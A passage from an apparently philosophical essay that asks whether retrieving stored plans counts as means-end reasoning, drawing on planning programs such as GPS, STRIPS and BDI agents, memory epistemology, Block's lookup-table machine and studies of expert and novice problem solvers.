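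We can infer less about what a planner does from a problem's difficulty when the problem is easy. In Liberatore's easy case, the planner can look up an answer that someone worked out earlier. In de Haan and colleagues' easy case, it tries the available actions to see which would connect the old plan to the new goal, which is a small amount of means-end reasoning.

The argument has more problems when applied to an actual program, because few programs have a general ability to adapt plans. AgentReuse, for example, adapts a stored travel plan by putting in new cities and dates. If users request only trips that fit the stored plans, this substitution is always enough and the system never faces a hard case. The theorems show that hard cases exist, but they don't show how often a planner will encounter one.

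Lance Fortnow makes a similar point in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about whether NP-complete problems have fast general solutions. Even if they don't, he writes, programs may still work well on the problems people care about. An algorithm that is faster in theory can also be no faster in practice. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its model had found a faster algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, the algorithm is an exhaustive search.

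A defender of the argument can reply that a planner without means-end reasoning will fail predictably when its library has no close match for a problem. Lee-Urban and Muñoz-Avila note that if the retrieved case is not similar enough to the new problem, adapting it still involves a search that may be exponential. A planner that can search will then slow down, while one that can only substitute will return a bad plan or none. One could test this by giving a planner problems less and less like the ones in its library and observing whether it slows down or fails.

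Such a test has to include problems that look familiar but need a very different plan. Liberatore's chauffeur problem differs from the stored one by a single condition, and so does the traveller's problem on the morning of the strike. A planner that only substitutes may fail on these despite the apparent close match. The tester also needs to know what is in the library, because a planner with a stored plan for strikes could solve the traveller's problem without reasoning about it. Failure also doesn't prove that a planner only substitutes, since one that searches may run out of time.

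A planner that keeps solving problems its stored plans could not cover can very probably reason about means. It does not have to do so every time, though. When the trains are running, for example, it may just retrieve its plan for taking the train and carry it out.

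## Whether planning from scratch also depends on stored plans

The traveller who retrieves her plan for taking the train relies on memory, but so does a newcomer who plans the same journey from scratch. He has to remember that trains go to the airport and that passengers need tickets. This suggests an argument that the two of them are doing much the same thing:

1. Planning from scratch retrieves stored knowledge of what single actions do.
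2. The stored units can be larger: a pair of actions, a longer sequence or a whole plan.
3. There is no size at which using a stored unit stops being reasoning.
4. So retrieving a whole plan differs from planning from scratch only in degree.

Planning programs are a good place to test this argument, because their designers have built planners that use stored units of almost every size.

### Looking up a single action

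Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began developing the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, both to solve problems and to study how people solve them. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes one version in detail. GPS starts with one object, such as a formula in logic, and tries to turn it into a target object. It compares the two, picks a difference, and looks up an *operator* (a permitted change) that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator can't yet be applied to the object, GPS sets a new goal of changing the object so that it can. After applying the operator, GPS compares the result with the target again.

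In Newell's example, GPS has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", where the letters stand for any statements. One difference is that R is on the wrong side, so GPS needs an operator that swaps the two sides of an "and". Another is that the first formula has an "if" where the second has an "or", so GPS needs an operator that rewrites one as the other. Applying both gives "(P or Q) and R", and swapping P and Q completes the solution.

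GPS finds its operators in a *table of connections*, which lists the operators that suit each kind of difference. Programmers supply a separate table for each subject. This version could handle two subjects, logic and a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals, and the core of GPS contains nothing about either. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, and the material on logic another 2,100.

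Each entry in the table lists an operator to try as a means of removing a particular difference, so it is like a stored plan with one step. Later planners also depend on such material, since someone has to provide their action descriptions for each domain (Hendler, Tate and Drummond 1990).

### Turning a plan into an action

The robot planner STRIPS searches in much the same way as GPS, but it can also store a finished plan and later use it like a single action. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, call such a stored plan a *macro operator*.

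In their simplest example, a robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. STRIPS first tries to prove, from its description of the rooms, that a box is already in room 1. When it can't complete the proof, it looks for an action whose effects would let the proof continue, and finds pushing the box through the door. The robot has to be in room 2 to do that, so getting there becomes the next goal. The resulting plan is to go through the door into room 2 and push the box back into room 1.

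The robot would rarely need exactly this plan again, so STRIPS generalizes it. Some actions may work only in a particular room, so STRIPS can't simply replace every name with a variable. It gives each mention of a room, door or box its own variable, then repeats its earlier proofs to find which variables must stand for the same thing. The proofs show that the robot must go to the room that contains the box. But the robot doesn't have to push the box back into its own starting room, so the macro operator also covers pushing the box into a third room.

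STRIPS stores the result in a *triangle table*. Each action has a column that lists its effects and shows how long they last. An extra column lists what the plan needs from the starting state. STRIPS marks every entry that a later action depends on, so the table contains much the same information as PRIAR's causal links.

These marks allow STRIPS to use part of a stored plan. In one experiment, it had a macro operator with six steps: go to a door, go through it, go to a box, push that box to another box, go to a second door, and go through that. The new problem was to get the robot through one room into the next, with no boxes involved. The marks showed that none of the other steps depended on going to the box or pushing it, so STRIPS left those two steps out.

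The second door was closed in the new problem, so STRIPS made opening it a further goal. It used three steps of the same macro operator to get the robot to that door, added a step to open it, and finished with the macro operator's last step.

Stored plans saved only half a minute on that problem, which took about seven minutes without them. On a problem with three boxes, they cut the time from 14 minutes to less than 5. Another problem needed eleven actions, and STRIPS could solve it only by joining two stored plans of five and six actions.

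Fikes and colleagues designed STRIPS to choose a macro operator the same way as a single action, by checking whether its effects would help achieve the goal. STRIPS can also use just four, three or one of the steps in a six-step macro operator as a unit. So it is hard to see how the size of a unit could determine whether STRIPS is reasoning.

### Methods and plan libraries

*Hierarchical planners*, such as the one inside PRIAR, rely on stored units throughout. To divide a broad task into smaller ones, they look up a stored recipe called a *method*. For example, a method for getting to the airport by train might apply only when trains are running and divide the task into getting to the station, buying a ticket and taking the train. The planner then looks up methods for these smaller tasks.

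The person who writes the methods decides how much of the plan to fix in advance. She could write many small methods that leave most choices to the planner, or one long method that lists every action from the front door to the check-in desk. The same program could use either. Large units also have their own advantage. In Pollock's example, someone who uses a step like "fly to Los Angeles" can plan the rest of a trip before finding out when the flights are.

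Many agent programs select nearly all their plans from a library. These *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents are inspired by Bratman's theory of plans. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe one of the first, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which controlled a robot named Flakey. They imagined the robot as an astronaut's assistant that could fetch a wrench on a space station and interrupt the errand to deal with a faulty jet.

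PRS has a library of procedures. Each has a condition that specifies when it is useful and a body made up mostly of subgoals. When PRS has a goal, it finds the procedures whose conditions match its goals and beliefs, chooses one, and looks for another procedure that would achieve the first subgoal. For instance, to get to another room, Flakey uses a procedure whose subgoals are to plan a path, leave its current room and follow the path.

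PRS starts acting before it has chosen procedures for the later subgoals. Georgeff and Lansky defend this with the example of driving to the airport, where the driver finds out only on the way which lane to get into.

### What the field calls it

Researchers on these agents often use "means-end reasoning" to mean selecting a stored plan. Georgeff and Lansky write that PRS can "reason about means and ends in much the same way as do traditional planners". They add that some of the options PRS considers don't come from means-end reasoning, because it selects some procedures in response to events such as a warning light. This implies that selecting a procedure for an existing goal does count as means-end reasoning.

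De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan state more explicitly in their survey, *BDI Agent Architectures*, that in practice means-end reasoning concerns adopting a recipe or pre-specified plan.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, use a different term for the step, *option generation*, and treat stored plans as a special form of belief about how to achieve things. The teaching slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* describe an agent that decides what to intend and then uses means-end reasoning to get a plan, which could mean building one or retrieving one.

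The name "means-end reasoning" is weak evidence about what these programs do. In Bratman's theory, means-end reasoning comes after an agent has decided on an end, and researchers can give the name to any component that supplies a plan at that point, even a lookup table. In the air traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe, an aircraft can often arrive on time in several ways, such as by flying low at full speed. The stored plans include only the most fuel-efficient ways, so much of the choice among means is made before the program selects a plan.

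Georgeff and Lansky also have a better reason for their claim than the name. A PRS procedure and its condition together specify what certain actions will achieve in certain circumstances. If PRS has that result as a goal and believes those circumstances hold, it can conclude that the procedure will achieve the goal now. This inference is very short, but so is the step from a difference to an operator in GPS.

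### A gradual series with different ends

Even if stored units can be any size, the two ends of the range may still differ in an important way. Noon is very different from midnight, even though no particular minute separates day from night. Pollock treats reuse as an alternative to planning. He says people solve simple problems by applying stored plans to them "without engaging in new planning".

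If retrieving a plan and planning from scratch differ only in degree, they belong in the same category, but that category need not be reasoning. Someone who shares Schank's view that planning is an illusion could conclude that neither is reasoning.

There is also one abrupt change in the series, which comes when a single stored unit covers the whole task and the planner no longer has to combine units. Suppose a journey takes twelve actions. A planner that stores single actions has to join twelve units, which takes eleven joins. Units of three actions reduce this to three joins, and units of six actions to one. If the planner has stored the whole journey as a single unit, it makes no joins.

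Very short plans built from scratch don't involve joins either. Someone who wants light and remembers what the switch does has a plan with one action and nothing to combine. So this difference is between combining units and using one by itself, not between small units and large ones.

### Two plans that undo each other

Combining plans takes more than carrying them out one after the other, because one plan may undo what another has achieved. Suppose block C is on top of block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner has a correct stored plan for each half of the goal:

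- *A on B*: move C to the table, then put A on B.
- *B on C*: put B on C.

The plans for putting A on B and B on C each work alone, but running one after the other fails in either order. If the planner starts with the plan for A on B, it can't then put B on C without taking A off again. If it starts with the plan for B on C, C is still on top of A, so the planner can't get to A without taking B off C.

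A planner that checks how the steps affect each other can solve the problem without any new actions. The robot can't pick up B once A is on it, so it must put B on C before putting A on B. It also can't pick up C once B is on it, so it must move C to the table before putting B on C. The only order that works is to move C to the table, put B on C, then put A on B. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly.

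Pollock's planner deals with conflicts in a similar way. It plans for each goal separately and merges the plans. If it finds that a step would destroy something another step needs, it tries changing the order of the steps.

Many BDI agents do not check for conflicts like this. De Silva and colleagues report that the simplest ones either work through their plans in order or take one step from each plan in turn, so one plan can destroy the preconditions of another. An agent that takes turns would solve the block problem if it happened to start with the plan for putting A on B. It would move C to the table, switch to the other plan and put B on C, then switch back and put A on B. If it started with the other plan, it would put B on C and then be unable to move C. Someone who saw only the successful run might think the agent had worked out the right order.

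Some agents compute in advance what the plans for each goal need and what they change, and postpone a goal that would cause a conflict. This wouldn't solve the block problem, because the agent would still carry out one whole plan before the other. Other agents simulate different ways of interleaving the individual steps and could find the right order, but this is search, even though all the plans come from a library.

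### How far the objection goes

Checking for interactions is the best candidate for a real boundary between retrieving plans and reasoning about means, and it is closely related to the derivation condition. A planner that works out the order of the blocks infers that these steps, in this order, would achieve both halves of the goal, while the agent that takes turns makes no such inference, even when it succeeds.

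But this boundary is not the one between planning from scratch and using stored plans. When STRIPS joined its five-step and six-step plans, it reasoned about how these large stored units fitted together, working out what the rooms would be like after the five steps and checking that the six could start from there. Conversely, a program could choose a single action, the smallest possible unit, for each of its goals without checking whether one action spoils another. It would be no better than the agent that takes turns.

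So the argument is right that the size of the stored units does not matter. But it is wrong that retrieving a plan and planning from scratch can differ only in degree, because a program that just retrieves plans may do no checking at all.

People often don't check for conflicts before they act either. According to Pollock, they assume that their plans will not interfere with each other, and drop the assumption if they notice a problem. He thinks any agent in a complicated world has to do this, because it can never be certain that it has found every conflict. The traveller may set off for the airport before she has considered whether the trip will clash with her plans for the evening. Requiring a complete check before every action would therefore be too strict. It is more reasonable to require that an agent look for conflicts to some extent and change its plans when it finds one. How many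 kinds of conflict it can detect is a matter of degree, so part of the continuity argument still holds.

Even if an agent uses only one stored plan, the steps within that plan could conflict. Fikes and colleagues found this when they generalized a plan for pushing one box to one place and a second box to another. Once variables had replaced the names, both boxes could be the same box, and STRIPS would have treated the plan as putting a single box in two places at once. They solved this by having STRIPS store with the plan the condition that the first box stays where it is only if the second box is a different one. STRIPS must still check that the boxes are different when it uses the plan later, but it does not have to find the conflict again.

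## Whether a stored plan carries the reasoning that produced it

People can save work as STRIPS does, by storing what they worked out the first time. Suppose the 8:10 train divides on the way, and only the front four carriages go on to the airport. The traveller discovered this in March, when she planned the journey from scratch, so she decided to sit at the front. By June she has forgotten that the train divides, but she still remembers the plan, including where to sit, and follows it unchanged.

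Replay like this is the hardest case for the view that reusing a plan is a form of means-end reasoning, because the traveller neither adapts the plan nor rechecks it. But she did work it out once, in March. People can rely on something they have proved without proving it again each time, so perhaps her earlier reasoning still counts when she reuses the plan in June.

### Reasoning that takes time

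Nobody can keep a long piece of reasoning in mind all at once. In *Content preservation*, the philosopher Tyler Burge (1993) quotes Descartes's point that by the end of a long deduction, people only remember having gone through the steps. Burge thinks they have still demonstrated the conclusion.

*Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (Christensen and Kornblith 1997) quotes and criticises passages in which Burge distinguishes two ways of relying on memory. Someone may argue that a result must be true because she remembers proving it and her memory is good, which makes a claim about her memory one of her premises. More often, someone in the middle of a proof uses an earlier result without any premise about her memory. Burge calls this use *purely preservative* memory. It keeps the earlier result available together with its *warrant*, which is whatever gave her the right to believe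 it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Tyler Burge (1946—)*). She does not need to understand why she may rely on her memory this way.

Burge writes about beliefs, but planning takes time too. When the traveller worked backward from the airport to her front door, she stopped thinking about why she needed a ticket once she had settled that she did. If she had broken off for lunch halfway through, she could have carried on afterwards without starting again. This suggests an argument about replay:

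1. People who reason rely on earlier steps without working them out again.
2. It makes no difference in principle whether they took the earlier step a minute ago or three months ago.
3. So the traveller's reasoning in March still supports what she does in June.

### Forgotten grounds

After lunch, the traveller could still have said why she needed a ticket, but in June she cannot say why she sits at the front. According to *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (Frise 2017), many philosophers credit Gilbert Harman with raising this problem for beliefs. Frise believes that fainting goats exist but has no idea how he learned it. If people had to give up every belief whose grounds they had forgotten, they would give up a great many.

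Harman answers that people may keep a belief unless they have a reason to drop it. They can't keep track of the grounds for everything they believe, and he thinks they should not try. Frise examines a narrower view, *preservationism*, on which a belief that was justified when it was formed and has been kept in memory stays justified unless something counts against it. Either view would let the traveller keep trusting her plan.

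Harman's principle and preservationism differ over plans that came from bad reasoning. Suppose another passenger misread the timetable in March and arrived at the same plan by luck. By June he has forgotten his reasons too, and they have the same beliefs about the journey. On Harman's principle, both are justified in keeping their belief, whereas on preservationism only she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes a wider dispute about such pairs. On *historical* theories, the past can directly affect what someone is justified in believing now. On *time-slice* theories, only a person's present state and circumstances matter, so two people who are now exactly alike must be equally justified, however well or badly they once reasoned.

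Jennifer Lackey objects to a further claim that preservationists often make, that memory can preserve justification but never add any. People sometimes store details without noticing them. On the morning of the strike, the traveller might picture the station forecourt and realise that taxis always wait there, although she had never thought about it before. Her belief is new, and her memory seems to justify it. Sven Bernecker replies that what she saw at the time already justified the belief, though she had not yet formed it.

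Lackey also describes cases in which forgetting restores justification. Suppose a colleague wrongly told the traveller in March that the airport carriages were at the back. She had no answer to him but stubbornly kept to her plan, so she was no longer justified in trusting it. By June she has forgotten the conversation, and her trust in the plan seems justified again. Thomas Senor replies that memory has added no justification here, because the original support was there all along and only the reason for doubt has gone.

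Lackey also points out that someone who knows she is generally careful has some reason to trust a belief even if she has forgotten where it came from, and this point matters more for stored plans than her other one. The traveller can tell herself in June that she would not sit at the front for nothing. This is a good reason, but it is not the one she had in March. The passenger who misread the timetable could say the same if he is usually careful. So the traveller's plan may be justified in June even if she has kept none of her original reasoning.

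Good reasoning in the past may not be enough to justify a belief now either. Christensen and Kornblith imagine Sam, who once learned for good reasons that the Vikings reached America before Columbus, but has forgotten those reasons. He would have forgotten the fact too if it did not fit so well with a crank's book he believes, which claims that the Vikings invented the electric light bulb. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sam's belief is no longer justified, because it has survived only through its links with nonsense.

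### Being justified and reasoning now

Even if preservationism is right and the traveller is justified in acting on her plan, it does not follow that she is reasoning. Preservationists want to explain how people can be justified in holding beliefs they are not thinking about, and Frise points out that most beliefs are like this. On their view, while the traveller was asleep in April, she was justified in believing that she should sit at the front of the train, but she was not reasoning about where to sit.

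After a lunch break, she would have used the earlier steps to reach a new one, and Burge's account explains how the new step could rest on them. In June her plan is complete, and she might draw no further conclusion from it. Or she might reason briefly that she needs to be at the airport by nine, that her usual plan gets her there from home on a weekday, and that today is a weekday, so she will use it. If she takes these facts to support using the plan, and uses it for that reason, she meets Boghossian's condition on inference. Like Kate with her bicycle instructions, she has then reasoned about whether to use the plan, but not about why she should sit at the front.

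Kambhampati makes a similar distinction. He counts past plans as planning knowledge, along with the preconditions and effects of actions. Planning itself is assembling this knowledge into a plan that can be carried out, and someone who has seen nearly the same problem before may have nothing left to assemble. On this view, the traveller planned in March, and in June she is using what she knows. That may be sensible, for the reasons Bratman and colleagues give for not reconsidering settled plans.

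However, forgetting the grounds for a plan makes it harder to correct. Frise imagines a woman called Brown who learned a fact from a textbook and has forgotten where. She now discovers that this textbook is mostly wrong, but sees no reason to change her mind about the fact. If the discovery destroys her justification, she cannot tell that she has lost it. If it does not, she is justified in keeping a belief on evidence that would no longer justify anyone in forming it. Frise thinks both answers are bad for preservationism.

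The traveller has the same trouble one morning when the loudspeaker announces that the 8:10 is running in reverse formation, with its carriages in the opposite order and the airport carriages at the back. In March she would have worked out at once that she should sit there, but in June she hears the announcement, takes her usual seat and ends up on the coast. She could not recognise the announcement as evidence that her plan would fail because she no longer had the reason for choosing that seat.

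### The lookup table

If stored reasoning made its user a reasoner, a machine could become one just by having a large enough store. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) describes such a machine to argue that it would have no intelligence at all. By intelligence he means having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than other people. He is arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it in conversation.

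English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such conversation in which at least one side's remarks are sensible. To keep the answers consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth.

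This machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed for an hour, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a good pun, a programmer would have thought of the pun and put it on the list. He concludes that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what happens inside the system, a view he calls *psychologism*.

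The list preserves a vast amount of good thinking without loss, and the machine delivers it at the right moments. Block compares this to a chess player called Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other.

In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had arisen by a cosmic accident and nobody had thought of any of the answers. It is unintelligent because it only matches and prints. So the origin of an entry is separate from the process that uses it. Likewise, looking up a plan does not become reasoning for the traveller in June just because she wrote it.

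### Too large to exist

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimates how many conversations it would have to store. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block assumes, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe.

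Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because the view he opposes is a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample can refute such a claim. He also suggests ways to make the machine smaller. The judge could be limited to Basic English, which has 850 words. The programmers could store the conversations as a branching tree, so that those with the same opening would share it. Since real people get bored and lose track, a machine that only had to match them could give some poor answers.

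A defender of the behavioural view could require an intelligent system to respond sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour. If that is right, the example does not show that inner processes matter.

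Block's reply about conceivability works as an objection to a definition, but it does not help show that an existing system is a lookup table. The size of the table required is still a reason to doubt that, as it was with planning problems.

### If the machine can change its entries

If Block's machine could adapt its entries, it might become more intelligent, depending on how it adapted them. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitates a psychiatrist, adapts a little. If someone types that the program doesn't agree with her, it swaps the pronouns and asks why she thinks so. Block considers this program entirely unintelligent, and suggests adding its tricks to his own machine to save memory. So a program can fit new material into a stored pattern without working out anything about what the result is for.

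Suppose the machine stores plans for 20 journeys, and any combination of ten problems can occur on the same day. Each journey then has 1,024 possible combinations, so a complete table needs 20,480 entries. A machine that could repair plans might need only the 20 basic plans and a description of each available action. On the day of a strike, it would repair the train plan much as the traveller did. Block says that the whole point of his machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence", but the repairing machine uses intelligence in place of stored entries.

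A machine that repairs stored plans could also produce plans that nobody had thought of. The programmers can name the colleague who came up with the pun, but for a repaired plan they may be able to name only the colleague who described what a taxi does. Novelty is not enough to show means-end reasoning, because a machine that swapped steps at random would also produce new plans. The repairing machine differs in that it makes a change because of what the change would achieve.

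Block's argument doesn't rule out machines like this. One objection to it is that it would credit any machine's intelligence to its programmers. He replies that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do even if their parents did a great deal to produce it. He admits that he can't say exactly how rich the processing has to be, but he treats echoing as a matter of degree, and the same plan can contain both echoes and new work. In the repaired travel plan, the machine copied the walk to the station from the stored plan but worked out the taxi itself. If it also rechecked the reasons for the walk, as a program using derivational analogy does, the walk would not be a mere echo either.

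### Borrowed plans

People get many of their plans from each other, often without the reasons. The announcement about reverse formation shows what difference this makes.

The traveller worked out the plan herself. If she remembers that the train divides, she will hear the announcement and move to the back. That small repair is a new piece of reasoning. If she has forgotten, having made the plan herself is not much help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the view that remembering is like reading one's own diary, relying on the testimony of a past self. One objection is that a person who has forgotten the reasons for two beliefs may still be better justified in one than in the other, whereas a diary would support both equally. But the comparison is apt for noticing a problem, because an entry that reads only "sit at the front" gives her nothing to connect with the announcement.

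She then passes the plan on to her brother. If she explains that the train divides, and he follows the explanation, he can draw the conclusion about the seat himself. He then has the reasoning too, and would understand what the announcement meant for him. If she only tells him to sit at the front, he does not have the reasoning and would not notice that the announcement affected him, although he could ring her and ask if something made him uneasy. He may still be justified in following her advice, since Burge holds that people are entitled, other things being equal, to accept what others tell them. Christensen and Kornblith point out that such a justification depends on the other person actually having said it. If the brother found out that he had dreamt the conversation, he would have no reason left to sit at the front.

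A neighbour also sits at the front every time because he likes the view. He has always reached the airport without knowing that the train divides. A new commuter copies him. Neither of them reasoned that sitting at the front was a way of getting to the airport, so the plan has no reasoning to carry, like the list that came about by accident. The commuter has some evidence for the plan because he has seen it work. But he wouldn't realise that the announcement mattered, and asking the neighbour wouldn't help. If he ended up at the coast, he would know that the plan had failed but not which part to change.

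On an ordinary morning, all of these people sit in the front carriages and arrive on time. Kambhampati describes the same difficulty in job interviews, where employers used to ask why manhole covers are round. A common answer is that a round cover can't fall into its own hole, while a square one could drop through along the diagonal. Kambhampati says the question may have revealed a candidate's analytical skills the first time anyone asked it, but now it mostly reveals that the candidate has studied a bank of interview questions.

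Suppose a candidate works out the answer to a question at her first interview and recites it at her second. At the second interview she is remembering the answer, though the reasoning behind it was her own. A rival who learned the same answer from a list is reciting the result of someone else's reasoning. Kambhampati says that taking a shortcut is not reasoning unless one can establish from first principles that the result is correct. By this standard, the candidate may still get credit for reasoning at her second interview, since she could probably work the answer out again, and so may the rival if he understood what he read. An employer wants to know whether they have this ability, but they can have it without using it, and neither needs it to recite the answer.

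An interviewer can find out more by changing the problem. She might ask about a manhole cover that is hinged to its frame. This cover can't fall in whatever its shape, so the usual reason for making it round no longer applies. A candidate who can only recite the standard answer may still defend round covers. Another might start the same answer, notice that the hinge matters, and say that a square cover would do. This method works at least until the new version gets into the question banks, and language models have trained on more of those than any candidate could read.

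## How far people plan from schemas and remembered cases

The traveller, the job candidate and her rival all relied partly on memory. Roger Schank thinks people do this almost all the time. In his 2009 essay calling planning an illusion, he claims there is little evidence that people can plan, rather than just choose from plans they already have.

Schank gives the example of visiting one's mother. Someone who has often made the trip knows several ways to get there and chooses one according to time, money, traffic and who else is coming. She barely thinks about the choice and might not be able to list the options. He adds that a sports coach's new play is always a variant of old ones.

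Unlike Hammond, Schank reserves the word "planning" for creating something from first principles. Yet in his own example, the visitor's choice depends on where she wants to go and what she knows about the traffic, so it meets the guidance condition for means-end reasoning and, at least partly, the sensitivity condition. Her plan is unoriginal, but that doesn't rule out means-end reasoning. Taking a taxi on the morning of the strike was also unoriginal, and the traveller had worked out why she needed one.

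Schank's evidence consists largely of anecdotes. A friend admired the wood and lines of his own boat, which turned out to be similar to a boat from his childhood. Schank once ordered Welsh rarebit in a restaurant, then realised that he had first eaten it on an exciting train journey when he was nine. These stories are about why people want things rather than how they get them, and getting the rarebit only required asking the waiter.

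Another of his anecdotes counts against his view. He had been putting off a call to his mother's doctor about her medication. Then he dreamt that a similar conversation about his daughter went well, and he woke feeling he could make the real call. He suggests that computers should dream too, to test new plans in imagined circumstances before acting. Testing a new plan this way involves more than choosing from a list.

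### Scripts and schemas

Schank's own research better explains how memory guides people. Someone who goes to a restaurant expects a host, a menu, a waiter and a bill, in that order. Schank calls this set of expectations, built up over many visits, a *script*. On a first trip to McDonald's nearly every expectation fails, because customers queue at a counter and pay before they eat. The next day, at Burger King, the same person remembers McDonald's and knows what to do. She relies on the script for ordinary restaurants and on her memory of one visit for the exception.

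A *schema* is a general pattern in memory for a type of problem, with slots for the details and usually a method of solution attached. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, gives an example from school algebra. A boat travels downstream for some time and then upstream for the same time. Let *b* be its speed in still water, *c* the speed of the current and *t* the time each way. The difference between the two distances is

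(*b* + *c*)*t* − (*b* − *c*)*t* = 2*ct*.

The boat's speed cancels out when it travels downstream and upstream for equal times. If a steamer travels downstream for 12 hours, then upstream for 12 hours, and is still 72 miles from its dock, the current must be 3 miles an hour. Someone who has the schema only needs to recognise the type of problem, fill in 12 and 72, and calculate. Someone without it may waste time trying to find the boat's speed.

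People can recognise a problem's type very early. VanLehn describes an experiment in which Hinsley, Hayes and Simon read algebra problems aloud slowly. More than half of the listeners settled on a schema before hearing a fifth of the text. After the words "A river steamer", one listener predicted that the problem would compare times upstream and downstream.

### Sorting physics problems

The best-known evidence that experts rely on schemas comes from a card-sorting task. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked everyone to sort the problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them.

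Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates mostly sorted by the objects in the problem, such as springs or blocks on a slope, while the PhD students sorted by the law they would use, such as the conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30. Chi and colleagues suggest that finding the law required deeper analysis of each problem.

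In a second set of 20 problems, the researchers varied the objects and the laws separately. Two of the problems differed only in the question at the end, but had to be solved with different laws. To sort these two by law, a person has to consider the question. An expert's choice of schema can therefore depend on the goal, as the guidance condition requires.

The researchers also asked two experts and two novices what they knew about various types of problem. For problems with a sloping surface, one novice listed many relevant details, such as the angle, the mass of the block and the friction. But he often named a condition, such as the block being at rest, without saying what to do about it. The experts named methods and often said when each would apply. So the experts and this novice all had schemas with slots, but the novice's contained few methods.

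In the last study, two experts and two novices thought aloud about how they would approach the second set of problems. One problem was to find the maximum compression of a spring when a block is dropped onto it. One expert thought of the conservation of energy as soon as she read that the block had been dropped. She then checked that the problem had a clear beginning and end and that no energy would be lost to friction. Both conditions held, so she equated the block's energy at the top with the spring's energy at the bottom.

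One of the novices remembered an equation for the force of gravity and another for the force of a spring. Both contained an *F*, so he set the two forces equal. But this gives the point at which the spring's push balances the block's weight, where the block is moving fastest, rather than the point of maximum compression, where it has stopped.

The expert's first idea came from memory, and on average she suggested a law after reading only a fifth of a problem. But she treated it as a guess and looked for evidence that it would work. On one problem she began with conservation of energy and then switched to conservation of angular momentum. She made the kind of inference that derivation requires when she found that a problem met the conditions for a law and concluded that the law would give her the answer.

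These studies were small, and the last two had only two experts each. In a similar task, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts judged mainly by the underlying principles but did clearly worse when superficial similarities conflicted with those principles (*The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*).

### Working forward and working backward

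Another difference between experts and novices seems to bear more directly on means-end reasoning. According to Hambrick (1998), *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) reports that novices work back from the quantity they have to find to the ones they know, while experts work forward from what they know.

Suppose a block starts from rest and slides down a slope of length *l* at an angle θ, where the coefficient of friction is μ, and a novice and an expert each want to find its speed *v* at the bottom. The novice remembers that *v*² = 2*al*. She doesn't know the acceleration *a*, so finding it becomes her next goal. For that she needs the forces on the block, which she can work out from the angle and the friction. The expert uses the same equations in the opposite order, starting with the forces to get *a* = *g*(sin θ − μ cos θ),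 where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and then calculating *v*.

The novice works much like a backward-searching planner. The expert, on this account, has a rule to calculate whatever he can from the quantities he already has. The rule does not mention the goal, so someone who followed only this rule would fail the guidance condition. It works well on textbook problems because most of them include little information that the solver doesn't need. It would be a slow way to plan a trip, because a traveller would have to consider many irrelevant things she could do from her front door before she thought of going to the airport.

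Real experts do not ignore the question. Chi and colleagues say only that the question matters less to experts than deciding which laws apply. The pair of problems that differed only in the last line shows that this decision can itself depend on the question. An expert may use the goal to choose a method and then work forward without thinking about the goal again.

Working backward isn't a reliable sign of a novice. Trafton and Reiser report that beginners learning the programming language LISP tended to reason forward, from the input towards the goal. VanLehn reviews studies of physics, chess and software design and finds that experts mostly use the same general strategies as people with a few hundred hours' training. People with only a few hours' training sometimes work quite differently.

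### The novice's method

Many psychologists contrast the use of schemas with *means-ends analysis*, the difference-reducing technique that the General Problem Solver used.

VanLehn describes a nine-year-old girl, Cathy, solving a puzzle in this way. Three men, Large, Medium and Small, weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds and must cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. Cathy sends Medium and Small across first. She then wants to send Large but sees that she can't, because "someone has to sail the boat back". So she has Small bring the boat back and Large cross alone. Medium then returns for Small, and they cross together.

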